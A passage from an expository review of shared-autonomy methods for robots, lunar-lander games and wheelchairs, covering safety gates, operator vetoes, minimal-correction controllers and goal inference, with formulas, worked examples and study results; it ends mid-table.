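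These guarantees apply to the estimated strategy, and they apply to the person only as far as the estimate is right. To know the strategy's probability of success to within 0.1, with 99% confidence, Jansen and colleagues need 265 commands. For an accuracy of 0.05, Cubuktepe and colleagues need 1,060. Both figures follow from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, which gives

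$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2\gamma^2}$$

for an error of γ, so halving the error takes four times as many commands.

But more data won't help if the person's behaviour changes. Cubuktepe and colleagues assume that people mean every command to satisfy the requirement and that they don't adapt to the controller's help. The first assumption fails whenever someone tests the system by deliberately making bad decisions. One of Jansen and colleagues' participants did this, and the controller corrected most of his bad decisions. That result is reassuring, but the proof doesn't cover it.

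The second assumption is probably more of a problem, because people adapt to machines they use regularly. Cubuktepe and colleagues altered their estimated human strategy by up to 0.5 and recomputed the protocol, which then differed from the original by up to 0.53. They didn't test how well an outdated protocol would work, but the difference suggests that a protocol computed from someone's first day with a wheelchair may be wrong a month later.

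A pure gate sometimes needs no model of the operator. If blocking always leads to the same fallback, such as staying in lane, and the controller allows only actions after which that fallback will still be safe, the machine stays safe whatever the operator does. But a gate can't move the machine to a goal, such as a wheelchair to an exit, so any guarantee of getting there depends on what the operator does.

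*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* deals with a case where the fallback is less obvious, a car following another on a single-lane road. It simulates the driver in ACT-R, a psychological model of how people perceive, remember and decide. A learning algorithm based on Angluin's L* then puts the simulated driver through many sequences of situations and builds an automaton that predicts the driver's responses. With four levels of distance to the car in front, the automaton has 13 states and 52 transitions.

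The researchers combine this automaton with models of the two cars and of sensor errors, and treat the whole as a game between the controller and everything that it cannot control. They use UPPAAL, a program that can solve such games, to find a strategy that keeps the car behind the one in front until it reaches its destination. The strategy has three modes:

- In *nominal* mode, the car accepts the driver's acceleration unchanged.
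- In *advisory* mode, when the gap is getting small, the controller gives a hint and the driver reconsiders.
- In *intervention* mode, when the gap is critical, the controller makes the car brake.

Only nominal mode leaves the driver's action unchanged without comment, and intervention again replaces the action instead of blocking it. In one recorded step, the driver chooses an acceleration of 2 and the car applies −1. The published record also has two nominal-mode steps where the driver chooses −2 and 0 but the car applies 1 both times, which the rule doesn't allow. The mismatch may just be a recording delay, but the researchers don't explain it.

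The guarantee holds only if the driver behaves as the automaton predicts. The automaton approximates a simulation, and the researchers have not yet tested it on people. The method also assumes that the controller can observe the driver's state of mind, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

If the controller braked early enough, it could keep the car from hitting the one in front with almost any driver. The model of the driver lets the controller wait to brake when it can count on a hint to work. So the less the controller interferes, the more its guarantee depends on predicting the driver correctly.

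### When the person holds the veto

The person can also block the controller. In *One Body, Two Minds*, Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a robotic hand that people wear on their left forearm. A learned controller closes the fingers when the hand's camera shows a familiar object within reach, and a headset then announces "grasped". The person moves the arm and nods to operate the tool in the hand. They can shake their head at any time to make the hand open.

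A shake of the head always does the same thing, so the person can't use it to choose a different grasp. The veto also ends once the hand is fully open. The controller can then act again, so someone who keeps the hand next to the same object may have to refuse a second time.

Forty-four able-bodied people tried the hand on five two-handed tasks, such as drilling a hole and lighting candles. Over three rounds, the average time for all five fell from 306 to 235 seconds. The share of tasks completed rose from 84.5% to 89.1%, though this could be chance. Participants rated their sense of control at 5.1 out of 7. They had the veto in every round, so these figures don't show its effect. Koczy and colleagues point out that people with impaired arms or hands, for whom such a device would be most useful, did not take part.

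The fall in completion time is relevant to the assumption that people don't adapt to a controller's help. Koczy and colleagues think participants were mainly learning when and how to position the hand so that the controller could grasp successfully. In a later, less controlled test, four people with more experience of the system shared tips and got their times down to 58 seconds on average.

A person with only a veto would be in the same position as the perfect fuel gate, able to undo a bad grasp but not to improve the next one. These participants also controlled the arm, so they could improve the controller's chances before it acted. Koczy and colleagues tested three versions of the controller, and surprisingly, the one trained on the least varied backgrounds did best, completing 93.6% of tasks against about 84% for the other two. The participants' control of the arm may explain this. Koczy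 and colleagues suggest that this version closed the hand only when the view closely matched its training, so people had to position the hand more carefully.

Positioning didn't solve every problem. The ice-cream scoop was designed for right-handed people and required an unusual grasp with the left hand. Even in the third round, participants completed that task only 79.5% of the time.

A veto also works only if the machine detects it. Participants rated the reliability of the head gestures at 4.8 out of 7, and some complained that the headset had to be tight for the gestures to work. Opening the hand is a sensible fallback when the hand is about to close on the wrong object, but less so when it is holding a running drill.

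## Changing the operator's command as little as possible

A gate can't fire the right engine when it blocks the wrong one. A controller that chose its own actions could, but it might fly the craft somewhere the operator doesn't want to go. As a compromise, minimal correction lets the controller execute an action the operator didn't choose, but requires it to stay as close to the operator's command as it can while still avoiding a bad result.

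Like a gate, such a controller doesn't need a list of goals. It can help someone driving home or someone who has just decided to pull into a car park, without knowing where either is going.

Staying close to the command also helps the operator. People control a machine partly by watching what their last command did and adjusting the next one. If the machine keeps doing something else, they lose this feedback and their commands get worse, so the controller also gets poorer information.

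### The nearest acceptable action

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a rule for a controller that learns by trial and error. Their method could work without knowing the machine's physics, the possible goals, or how the operator would pursue each goal. Earlier methods tended to assume some of this knowledge.

Their controller receives the operator's current command together with the state of the machine, as if the command were one more sensor reading. In their main test, another version of Lunar Lander, the landing site changed with each attempt and only the operator could see it. The controller had to learn from experience to infer the site from the operator's commands.

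A neural network then estimates the value of each action, which is the total discounted reward expected after taking it. The reward in training had two parts. One penalized speed and tilt, which are dangerous wherever the operator is going. The other, given at the end of each attempt, was a large bonus for landing at the right site or a large penalty for crashing.

An ordinary controller of this type would always take the action with the highest value. This one first discards every action that is much worse than the best, and then executes whichever of the rest is most similar to the operator's command. With E for the operator, as before, the rule is

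$$a = \underset{a \,:\, Q'(a) \,\geq\, (1-\alpha)\,Q'(a^{*})}{\arg\max} \; f(a, a^{E}), \qquad Q'(a) = Q(a) - \min_{b} Q(b)$$

where Q is the estimated value, a* is the best action and f measures similarity. The tolerance α lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the best action is acceptable. At 1, every action is acceptable, so the machine simply obeys the operator. Subtracting the lowest value sets the worst action to zero, which keeps the rule workable when all the values are negative.

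Suppose a lander has a main engine, which can be on or off, and a side thruster that pushes left or right. The operator commands a push to the left with the main engine off.

| Action | Q | Q' | Parts that match the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, main engine off (the command) | −20 | 20 | 2 |
| Left, main engine on | 50 | 90 | 1 |
| Right, main engine on | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Right, main engine off | −40 | 0 | 1 |

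With a tolerance of 0.2, an action needs a Q' of at least 80. Both actions that fire the main engine qualify, and the controller picks the one that pushes left. This adds the engine that the operator missed and keeps the rest of the command, even though pushing right has a slightly higher value. With a tolerance of 0, the controller would push right. With a tolerance of 0.8 or more, it would execute the command unchanged.

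Reddy and colleagues chose this form because rescaling all the values or shifting them by the same amount doesn't change the result. But the result does depend on the worst action available, and one disastrous option makes the rule more lenient towards actions that are merely bad. If the value of the last action in the table fell from −40 to −940, the operator's command would have a Q' of 920 out of a maximum of 1,000 and would pass easily at a tolerance of 0.2, even though the command would be no better than before.

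### Fewer crashes, but not many more landings

Reddy and colleagues first tested the rule with surrogate operators, programs that stand in for a person. The "laggy" operator flew well but repeated its previous action 85% of the time. The "noisy" operator took a random action 30% of the time. The "sensor" operator fired the side thrusters towards the landing site and never used the main engine.

| Surrogate operator | Success alone | Success with controller | Crashes alone | Crashes with controller |
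|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15.0% | 28.7% | 75.0% | 18.6% |
| Noisy | 15.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% | 16.0% |
| Sensor | 0% | 6.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

The controller reduced crashes much more than it increased successes. With the laggy operator, the share of attempts that ended in neither a success nor a crash rose from 10% to about 53%. In those attempts, the lander presumably came down in the wrong place or ran out of time. The controller by itself succeeded only 2.6% of the time, as expected, because it couldn't observe the landing site.

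Staying close to the command did not help the sensor operator. When Reddy and colleagues varied the tolerance, using a reward modified to help this operator, a tolerance of 0 worked best. The operator's commands showed where to go, but following them was a poor way to get there, so the controller performed best when it used them only to infer the destination and gave no preference to actions that resembled them.

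Twelve people then flew the lander for 30 attempts with the controller and 30 without. The lander had sturdier legs than in the standard game, which was too hard for them. The tolerance was 0.6 while participants pressed a key and 0 when they pressed none. Every participant succeeded significantly more often with the controller and crashed significantly less often. Participants flying with the controller also succeeded more often than the controller flying alone, but they crashed more often. Some participants found that the controller was inconsistent and stabilized the lander too aggressively at the expense of its descent.

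In the last test, four people had to land a real quadrotor on a pad with its camera pointing at a particular object, such as a red chair. The controller was given the pad's location but not which object the camera had to face. People rarely reached the pad on their own but consistently did so with the controller's help.

However, this test provides little evidence about the nearest-acceptable-action rule. The tolerance was 1 whenever the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the drone obeyed every command exactly and the controller flew only when the person let go. Participants turned the camera towards the object first, then let the controller fly to the pad. This division of labour was sensible, but it meant that the person and the controller took turns. Reddy and colleagues regard the evidence from four people as mainly anecdotal.

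The rule also has to compare the values of all available actions, which is easy with the lander's six or the drone's 18 but not with a joystick that can take any position. Later work mostly uses continuous corrections.

### Adding a small residual

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, had the controller add a correction, or *residual*, to the operator's command. If the operator sets the main thruster to 0.3 and the controller adds 0.4, the craft executes 0.7. Writing r for the residual, the executed action is

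$$a = a^{E} + r$$

A controller rewarded only for avoiding crashes might cancel every command and keep the craft still. Schaff and Walter therefore made the size of the residual the thing to minimize and turned safety into a constraint:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\|r\|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) > d$$

Here π is the controller's policy, J is the expected total reward and d is a threshold that the designer sets. The reward does not depend on the goal. For the lander, it penalizes crashing, leaving the screen and, slightly, using fuel. It favours flying slowly and upright, but gives nothing for landing in the right place, because the operator is responsible for that.

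To solve this, they combined both parts into one objective with a multiplier λ that adjusts during training:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\lambda \geq 0} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\|r\|\big] + \lambda\,\big(d - J(\pi)\big)$$

A higher λ gives the controller more reason to make the craft safe, and a lower one more reason to shrink its corrections. λ rises while the reward is below the threshold and falls once the reward is above it. The constraint applies to the average over many flights, so a controller can satisfy it and still crash occasionally. Formal methods are meant to give much stronger guarantees.

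The controller trained with surrogate operators that imitated recordings of novices. The results below come from a simulated lander and a simulated drone that had to reach a floating target.

| Task and surrogate operator | Success alone | Success with controller | Crashes alone | Crashes with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, laggy | 38.9% | 62.4% | 56.7% | 29.3% |
| Lander, noisy | 19.9% | 60.2% | 79.4% | 16.1% |
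| Lander, imitated novice | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 1.5% |
| Drone, laggy | 67.6% | 68.6% | 23.4% | 20.0% |
| Drone, noisy | 77.2% | 86.8% | 21.2% | 0.2% |
| Drone, imitated novice | 1.8% | 0.3% | 90.0% | 0.1% |

The imitated novices crashed on almost every flight alone but almost never with the controller. They still didn't complete the task, because the controller's objective included nothing that would guide them to complete it.

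Real people did much better. Sixteen participants flew the lander with this controller and with a placebo that left their commands unchanged, without knowing which was which. With the controller they landed successfully 90% of the time on average, and each of them did significantly better than with the placebo. Every participant also improved when using the same controller to fly to a floating target, a task it had not trained for. They did the two tasks in random order. This is good evidence that a controller can help without knowing the goal, at least when the operator can steer towards it once the craft is stable.

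Schaff and Walter note that people assisted by the earlier nearest-action controller succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time. They caution that the two tests differed, because their lander had continuous controls and the earlier one had sturdier legs.

The drone results were more mixed. Of another 16 participants, 11 crashed significantly less often with the controller, but only seven succeeded significantly more often. The controller was often seen overriding commands to stabilize the drone, so more flights ran out of time.

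The choice of constraint probably explains this. The drone's reward favoured low speed and level flight, but a quadrotor has to tilt to travel sideways, so penalising tilt partly penalises travel. A constraint that does not include the goal can still favour some goals over others, here hovering over travelling.

Earlier tests of residual correction used simulated flight. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a residual controller with 16 people who used a real robot arm to thread nuts and insert pegs.

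### Counting interventions

A residual correction can be small and still be applied at every moment. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) limited how often the controller intervenes instead of how much it changes the command. They counted an intervention whenever the machine executed anything other than the operator's command, and compared three ways of limiting interventions.

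The first was a budget, a fixed number of interventions per attempt. The controller can observe how many it has left, so it can learn to save some for later. Once the controller has used them all, the machine executes every operator command unchanged, and the controller loses reward each time it tries to intervene again. Only the budget sets a strict limit, so a controller with no interventions left can't prevent a crash.

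The second was a fixed penalty of λ for every intervention, so the controller gains from intervening only if the expected improvement exceeds λ. Tan and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid where the score drops by 10 points for stepping into water and rises by 10 for reaching the target. With a high penalty, the controller corrects the simulated person only when they are about to step into the water. As the penalty falls, it also guides them towards the target.

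The right penalty depends on the scale of the rewards, which a user can hardly be expected to know. In the third method, the user sets a target rate of intervention c and the penalty adjusts itself after each step:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\,(c - I)$$

where η is a small constant and I is 1 if the controller intervened and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10%, each intervention raises the penalty by 0.9η and every other step lowers it by 0.1η. The changes cancel out when the controller intervenes on one step in ten.

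They tested all three on Lunar Lander with four surrogate operators, and on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with a noisy one. The fixed penalty worked best, doing better than the nearest-acceptable-action rule in almost every case. In Mario, it reached a nearly optimal score while intervening on 21% of steps. The budget did about as well as the nearest-acceptable-action rule with three of the lander's operators but very badly with the laggy one, which took much longer to land and so needed more help than the budget allowed.

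The self-adjusting penalty was the easiest to set, but it didn't hold interventions to the target rate. Tan and colleagues describe a target of 0.1 as meaning that the user doesn't want to lose control more than 10% of the time. The controller tended to intervene often at any setting, because it stepped in whenever the benefit outweighed the penalty. They acknowledge that the method can't serve a user who wants very few interventions.

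No people took part in these tests. Tan and colleagues assumed that fewer interventions would give users a better experience, but a later study with drivers casts doubt on this.

### Correcting early and gently

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two safety filters in a study of 83 people driving in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. A conventional "last-resort" filter is designed to leave the driver alone for as long as possible. It intervenes only when the car is about to reach a state from which no control could keep it safe, and then it overrides the driver completely.

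Their own filter starts earlier and changes less. It builds on an established technique called a control barrier function, which assigns each state x a safety margin h(x). The filter executes the action nearest to the driver's that doesn't use up the margin too quickly:

$$\min_{a} \; \|a - a^{E}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_{t+1}) \geq (1-\kappa)\,h(x_t)$$

If κ is 0.1 and the margin is 10, no single step may reduce the margin below 9. When a driver approaches a sharp bend too fast, the system therefore applies some braking before the situation becomes critical. However, the car may have to stay within a smaller region than the last-resort filter would allow.

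Earlier filters of this kind needed a model of the car's physics. Oh and colleagues avoided this by training a neural network, on experience from the simulator, to estimate how safe each action is in a given state. This makes the method far easier to apply to a complicated machine, but the network only approximates the true safety value, and its errors weaken the mathematical guarantee.

Compared with no filter, the filter that makes slight corrections improved safety and satisfaction without reducing drivers' sense of control. Compared with the last-resort filter, it made drivers feel more comfortable and more in control, and it was at least as robust. Abrupt overrides can surprise and confuse drivers, especially when they ignore what the driver is doing. The number of interventions is thus a poor measure of how much control people feel they have, because a driver may mind ten slight corrections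 less than one sudden takeover.

### Stepping in only when it helps every goal

In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) also objected to penalizing every intervention, since only unnecessary ones do harm. In their method, Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA), the controller uses a diffusion model to turn the operator's command into something closer to what an expert would do. A separate test then determines whether the controller's action or the operator's is executed.

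The test compares the two actions under every goal the operator might have. Writing C for the controller and G for the set of goals, it computes

$$A = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \operatorname{sign}\big(Q(s, a^{C} \mid g) - Q(s, a^{E} \mid g)\big)$$

Each goal contributes +1 to A if the controller's action is better for it and −1 if the operator's is. The controller steps in only if its action is better for every goal, which makes A equal to 1. Suppose there are nine possible landing sites and the controller's action is better for eight of them. Then A is 7/9, and the operator keeps control.

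Flipping over is bad whichever of the nine sites the operator is aiming for, so the controller can prevent it. The controller doesn't correct a drift to the left, because that is good for some sites and bad for others. It intervened most often at the start of a flight, when a random force knocks the lander off balance, and at touchdown.

Eight people with no experience of the game each flew 90 attempts alone, 90 with the diffusion controller always active and 90 with IDA. They didn't know which they were using.

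| | Landed at the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Controller always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The always-active controller crashed least, but on 28% of attempts the craft stayed in the air too long or came down in the wrong place. IDA almost eliminated these failures but had a few more crashes. Participants found IDA easier to use than the always-active controller and felt more in control with it. They rated their influence over the lander with IDA about as high as when they flew alone.

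McMahan and colleagues also compared their test with the fixed penalty using surrogate operators and similar simple networks for both methods. The noisy operator landed successfully 83% of the time with their test and 58% with the penalty. The laggy operator's success rates were 96% and 76%.

The IDA paper supports the method with a theorem. If the operator is close to optimal, the combined system does at least as well as the operator alone, and if the operator is very poor, it does at least as well as the controller. The paper concludes that IDA doesn't make human performance worse, but the theorem covers only these two extremes.

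For everyone in between, the proof bounds the possible loss by

$$\beta R \left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{2} D$$

where β is the (weighted) rate of intervention, R is the range of rewards in one step, γ is the discount factor and D measures how much the two policies differ. With γ = 0.99, β = 1% and D = 1, the bound is about 98R. The difference between the best and worst possible totals is only 100R, so the bound allows almost any loss. The guarantee for very poor operators has a gap too. An action can be terrible for the operator's own landing site but good for another one, and then the controller won't step in.

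Another weakness is that Q comes from an expert policy, so it measures how well things would go if an expert took over after the current action. An expert might recover from a steep dive that a beginner could not, so the test may let a beginner continue for too long. This could be one reason people crashed more often with IDA than with the always-active controller, though nobody has tested it.

### When a small change reverses the command

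Apart from IDA, all of these methods measure either how far the executed action is from the command or how often the two differ. Neither measure reflects what the operator meant. If someone steers gently left, at 0.1, and the controller adds 0.2 to the right, the machine turns right. The same correction to a hard left turn of 0.8 would leave it at 0.6, still clearly left. Small corrections are therefore most likely to reverse the commands of people making fine adjustments. When a wheelchair is heading straight at a post, a slight change in steering determines which side it passes on.

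The similarity measure in the nearest-acceptable-action rule makes this worse, because it only counts how many parts of two actions match. In an example Reddy and colleagues give for the quadrotor, moving left while turning clockwise matches moving left while turning counter-clockwise in one part. It would also match moving left without turning in one part. If the controller can't allow the clockwise turn, the rule therefore ranks not turning and turning the wrong way equally, although the difference matters a great deal to someone trying to point a camera.

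The residual method penalizes the average size of corrections, so a correction of 1 on a single step receives the same penalty as a correction of 0.01 on each of a hundred steps, even though the first could reverse a command and the operator might not notice the second.

One could forbid the controller to reverse the operator's direction. Broad and colleagues' filter comes close to this. It blocks a command that opposes the controller's and substitutes its own only when the state is unsafe. But the operator would sometimes want a command reversed, as when a driver turns towards a barrier by mistake. A strict ban would prevent the controller from supplying the right action in such cases, which is also the main weakness of a gate.

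It makes more sense to allow reversals only where obeying the command would be dangerous. The racing filter does roughly this, since it leaves the command unchanged as long as the safety margin isn't shrinking too fast. How well this works depends on how danger is defined. If the definition includes tilting, as it did for the simulated drone, the controller may keep opposing an operator who is only trying to fly somewhere.

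IDA addresses the objection most directly because it compares the results of two actions instead of the actions themselves. It can reverse a command, but only if the reversal is better for every goal on its list. This protects the operator as long as the list includes what they want. If the goals are all destinations, passing the post on the right might be better for each of them, and the controller would then override someone who wanted to pass on the left to talk to a friend.

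The test also loses part of the appeal of minimal correction, because the controller now needs a set of possible goals and a way to value actions for each. McMahan and colleagues partly avoid this by treating the positions the machine could reach next as stand-in goals. In a simulated arm-reaching task, this raised a noisy operator's score from 1.6 to 2.9 targets a minute, compared with 3.3 when the controller knew the real range of goals.

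A longer list of possible goals makes the controller more cautious, because any one of them can prevent it from helping. A site on the far left can stop the controller from making a useful correction even when the operator is plainly heading for one of the sites on the right. McMahan and colleagues suggest giving unlikely goals less weight or dropping them, which would require the controller to estimate what the operator is trying to do.

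## Inferring the operator's goal before helping

A controller can use an operator's movements to estimate their goal, and then do far more than remove errors. Suppose someone uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a bottle. Minimal correction can keep the arm from hitting the table. If the controller has inferred that the bottle is the goal, it can also choose the path and turn the gripper to the right angle, which is hard to do with a joystick.

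Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, argue that predicting the operator's goal from movement is often faster and more natural than having the operator select the target, such as a bottle, on a screen beforehand. They also argue that it lets people change their minds halfway.

### Blending the command with a prediction

Dragan and Srinivasa's controller predicts the goal, works out how the arm should move to reach it, and executes

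$$(1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

where U is the arm position the operator asks for next, P is the position the controller predicts it should take next, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the arm obeys the operator, and at 1 it follows the prediction.

Many older methods are special cases of this formula. A force field that pushes a robot away from obstacles amounts to a blend with a constant α. A robot that finishes the grasp by itself once it is close enough switches α from 0 to 1.

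Averaging can cancel opposite commands, but Dragan and Srinivasa prove that it can't trap the operator permanently unless the controller opposes every possible command with exactly the weight that cancels it. Outside that case, the arm can always move, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will move somewhere sensible.

To predict the goal, a controller could simply pick the object nearest to the gripper. Dragan and Srinivasa prefer to take account of where the movement began, by comparing the operator's route with the best route to each object:

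$$P(g \mid \text{movement}) \propto P(g)\, \exp\big(-(\text{cost via the current position} - \text{lowest cost from the start})\big)$$

Suppose cost is path length in suitable units. The direct route to a cup is 10 and the route through the arm's current position is 14, so an operator who wants the cup has made a detour of 4. The figures for a bottle are 12 and 13, a detour of 1. The bottle is then e³, or about 20, times as likely as the cup, even if the cup is nearer now.

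The weight α should depend on how confident the controller can be in its prediction. One suggested measure of confidence is the probability of the predicted goal. Another is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to that goal and D is a cut-off, so confidence rises as the arm approaches the goal. A "timid" controller keeps α small even when confidence is high, and an "aggressive" one makes α large even when confidence is low.

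Dragan and Srinivasa tested aggressive help with eight people who steered an arm towards the farther of two objects. It was preferable on hard tasks, but opinions were split on easy ones. This may explain why users in one earlier study preferred full autonomy for a complex planning problem, while users in another preferred manual control for grasping objects. In a longer version of the work, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they conclude that the weight given to the robot's help should also depend on confidence in the user.

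### Acting on a belief instead of a guess

Most controllers of this type give little or no help until one goal is likely enough, then commit to it and ignore the alternatives.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, treat the goal as a hidden part of the state instead. This turns the problem into a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the controller keeps a probability for everything it can't observe. Here that is the *goal belief*, b(g), the probability of each goal g. The controller then picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

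$$a = \underset{a}{\arg\min} \sum_{g} b(g)\, C_g(s,a)$$

where C_g(s, a) is the total cost of taking action a in state s and then continuing to goal g.

An exact solution would also consider what each action might reveal about the goal, but this takes too long to compute. Hindsight optimization instead assumes, in effect, that the goal will become known right after the next action. The controller therefore never acts just to find out what the operator wants, and asking the operator outright requires a different method.

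### Two objects on a table

Suppose a gripper is 40 centimetres from both a cup and a bottle. The cup is 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the bottle 30 degrees to the right. The controller initially gives each object a 50% probability of being the operator's goal. The operator then pushes the joystick 9 degrees to the left.

Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's probability by the likelihood of this command if that were the goal, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The likelihoods require a model of how people steer. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, use one in which people mostly aim at their goal and large errors are rare. With h for the operator's command, it is

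$$P(h \mid g) \propto \exp\big(-10\,(0.7\,\theta + 0.3\,m)\big)$$

where θ is the angle between the command and the direction of the goal, in radians, and m measures how far the strength of the push is from ideal. Both objects are equally far away, so m is the same for each and cancels.

| | Cup | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the command | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Angle between command and object | 21° | 39° |
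| Relative likelihood, exp(−7θ) | 0.077 | 0.0085 |
| Belief after the command | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A slight push to the left is enough to raise the cup's probability to 90%, and a second identical push would raise it to 99%. The probability rises too quickly because the rule treats each command as independent evidence. Farhadi and colleagues' system can update about 27 times a second, so an unsteady hand that leans left for a tenth of a second counts as two or three separate pieces of evidence. The system therefore smooths the probabilities over time. If its smoothing factor of 0.85 is the weight on the old probability, the first push would raise the cup's probability to only 56%.

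Now let the controller choose a step of 10 centimetres, with the remaining distance as the cost.

| Step | Left to cup (cm) | Left to bottle (cm) | Expected at 50/50 | Expected at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the cup | 30.0 | 36.1 | 33.0 | 30.6 |
| Straight ahead | 31.7 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Towards the bottle | 36.1 | 30.0 | 33.0 | 35.5 |

When the cup and the bottle are equally likely to be the operator's goal, the best step is straight ahead, which brings the gripper 8.3 centimetres closer to either object. A controller that waited until it was certain of the goal would not have moved. When the cup is 90% likely, the best of the three possible steps is towards the cup. A controller free to choose any direction would head about 25 degrees left, slightly to the right of the cup, in case the operator wants the bottle.

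When the cup and the bottle are equally likely to be the operator's goal, how much the controller can do depends on where the objects are. If the cup were on the far left and the bottle on the far right, no step would bring the gripper closer to both.

### Uncertainty as the weight

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use the goal belief both to choose where to go and to decide how much control the operator keeps. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, scaled so that it is 1 when all n goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain:

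$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{g} b(g)\log b(g)$$

Their controller plans ten time steps ahead. At each step, it weighs two aims for the gripper's position p:

$$\min_{p}\; \hat{H}\,\|p - p^{E}\|^2 + (1-\hat{H}) \sum_{g} b(g)\,\|p - g\|^2$$

The first term pulls the gripper towards the position the operator has asked for, $p^{E}$, and the second towards the likely goals. The full version also tracks orientation and sets limits on speed and on closeness to obstacles. When none of those limits matters, the minimum is

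$$p = \hat{H}\,p^{E} + (1-\hat{H}) \sum_{g} b(g)\,g$$

which is Dragan and Srinivasa's blending formula with α = 1 − Ĥ, and with the average position of the goals, weighted by belief, as the prediction.

For the cup and the bottle, Ĥ is 1 at 50/50, so the operator has full control and the controller does not contribute the useful step straight ahead. At 90/10, Ĥ is 0.47 and the controller has slightly more than half of the weight. The second term then pulls towards a point on the line between the objects, 4 centimetres from the cup. There is often nothing to grasp at the average position of two objects, so it makes sense to give this term little weight until one goal clearly dominates.

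The weight also depends on the number of goals. If one of six objects has a probability of 90% and the other five share the remaining 10% equally, Ĥ is 0.27. The most likely goal has the same probability as before, but the operator's share falls from 47% to 27%.

Twenty people used this controller to pick three items from a container of six, in a set order. It inferred the goal from joystick movements and eye tracking, since people tend to look at what they are about to pick up. One comparison controller weighted the possible targets by distance. The other left the operator in control until the gripper was close to a preset target, and then took over.

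| | Intent-informed | Takes over near a preset target | Weighted by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item (s) | 4.4 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
| Path length (m) | 0.47 | 0.84 | 2.37 |
| Total joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

Participants gave 60% less input with this controller than with the better alternative, and felt about equally in control. None of their ratings differed significantly between the two. The distance-weighted controller did badly because it sometimes pulled the arm towards the wrong item when items were close together.

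The results don't separate the effect of the entropy rule from that of the eye tracker, which only the intent-informed controller used to infer goals. Genua and colleagues plan to test the system without gaze. They didn't include plain teleoperation in the comparison, so it is unclear how much any of the three controllers helped.

### Learning how much to help

Entropy can't distinguish two objects side by side from two at opposite ends of the table, because the belief is 50/50 in both cases. Farhadi and colleagues' system, BRACE, learns the weight instead. It executes

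$$(1-\gamma)\,h + \gamma w$$

where w is the command of an expert policy trained separately. A neural network sets γ using the whole goal belief, the state of the machine, and constraints such as nearby obstacles.

BRACE also trains the goal inference and the assistance together. Farhadi and colleagues first fitted the inference to 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known goals. On new movements, it identified the goal 75% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91% after half. But they noticed that accurate probabilities could still lead to badly timed help, such as backing off in a narrow passage. In joint training, a poor result changes both the goal inference and the weight given to assistance.

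In tests, the system succeeded 81.5% of the time when the inference stayed fixed after the first stage, and 94.9% when training continued on both parts. Training both from scratch gave 90.7%, so the recorded movements also helped.

A belief adjusted to produce good control may no longer be an accurate probability. BRACE limits this by rewarding the system for assigning a high probability to the true goal. Anyone showing the belief to the operator as a percentage would still need to recheck its accuracy after training.

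#### The theorems

Farhadi and colleagues prove that the best γ decreases as uncertainty about the goal grows and increases as constraints tighten. The first result assumes, among other things, that extra help benefits the true goal more than the average goal. This is plausible when the expert heads for one particular object. It fails for the step straight ahead between the cup and the bottle, because that step is equally good for both. There, even 50/50 uncertainty about the goal is no reason for the controller to help less.

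The proof also applies only to beliefs that become more certain of the true goal. Entropy also falls when a controller becomes confident in the wrong goal, and the theorem does not justify giving more help in that case.

A second theorem shows that a controller that uses its whole belief about the operator's goal does at least as well, in expectation, as one that uses only its single best guess, because it picks the weight that is best on average over all goals. Farhadi and colleagues estimate that this advantage grows with the square of the differences between the goals' ideal weights.

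Their formula overstates the size of the advantage, as a simple case shows. Suppose there are two goals, the less likely one has probability q, and their ideal weights differ by Δ. If utility falls off quadratically around each ideal weight, with curvature k, the advantage is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,k\,q^{2}\Delta^{2}$$

The approximation gives q instead of q², so it is too large by a factor of two for a 50/50 belief and by a factor of ten for a 90/10 belief. The main conclusion still holds, because using the whole belief is most useful when the goal is uncertain and different goals call for different amounts of help.

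#### The experiments

Twelve people used a game controller to steer a cursor past obstacles to targets under five conditions. Two of the conditions used minimal-correction methods: Reddy and colleagues' controller and IDA.

| | Success | Time (s) | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | 8.44 | 0.43 |
| Participant sets γ | 86.8% | 4.50 | 0.82 |
| Reddy and colleagues' controller | 89.8% | 5.62 | 0.75 |
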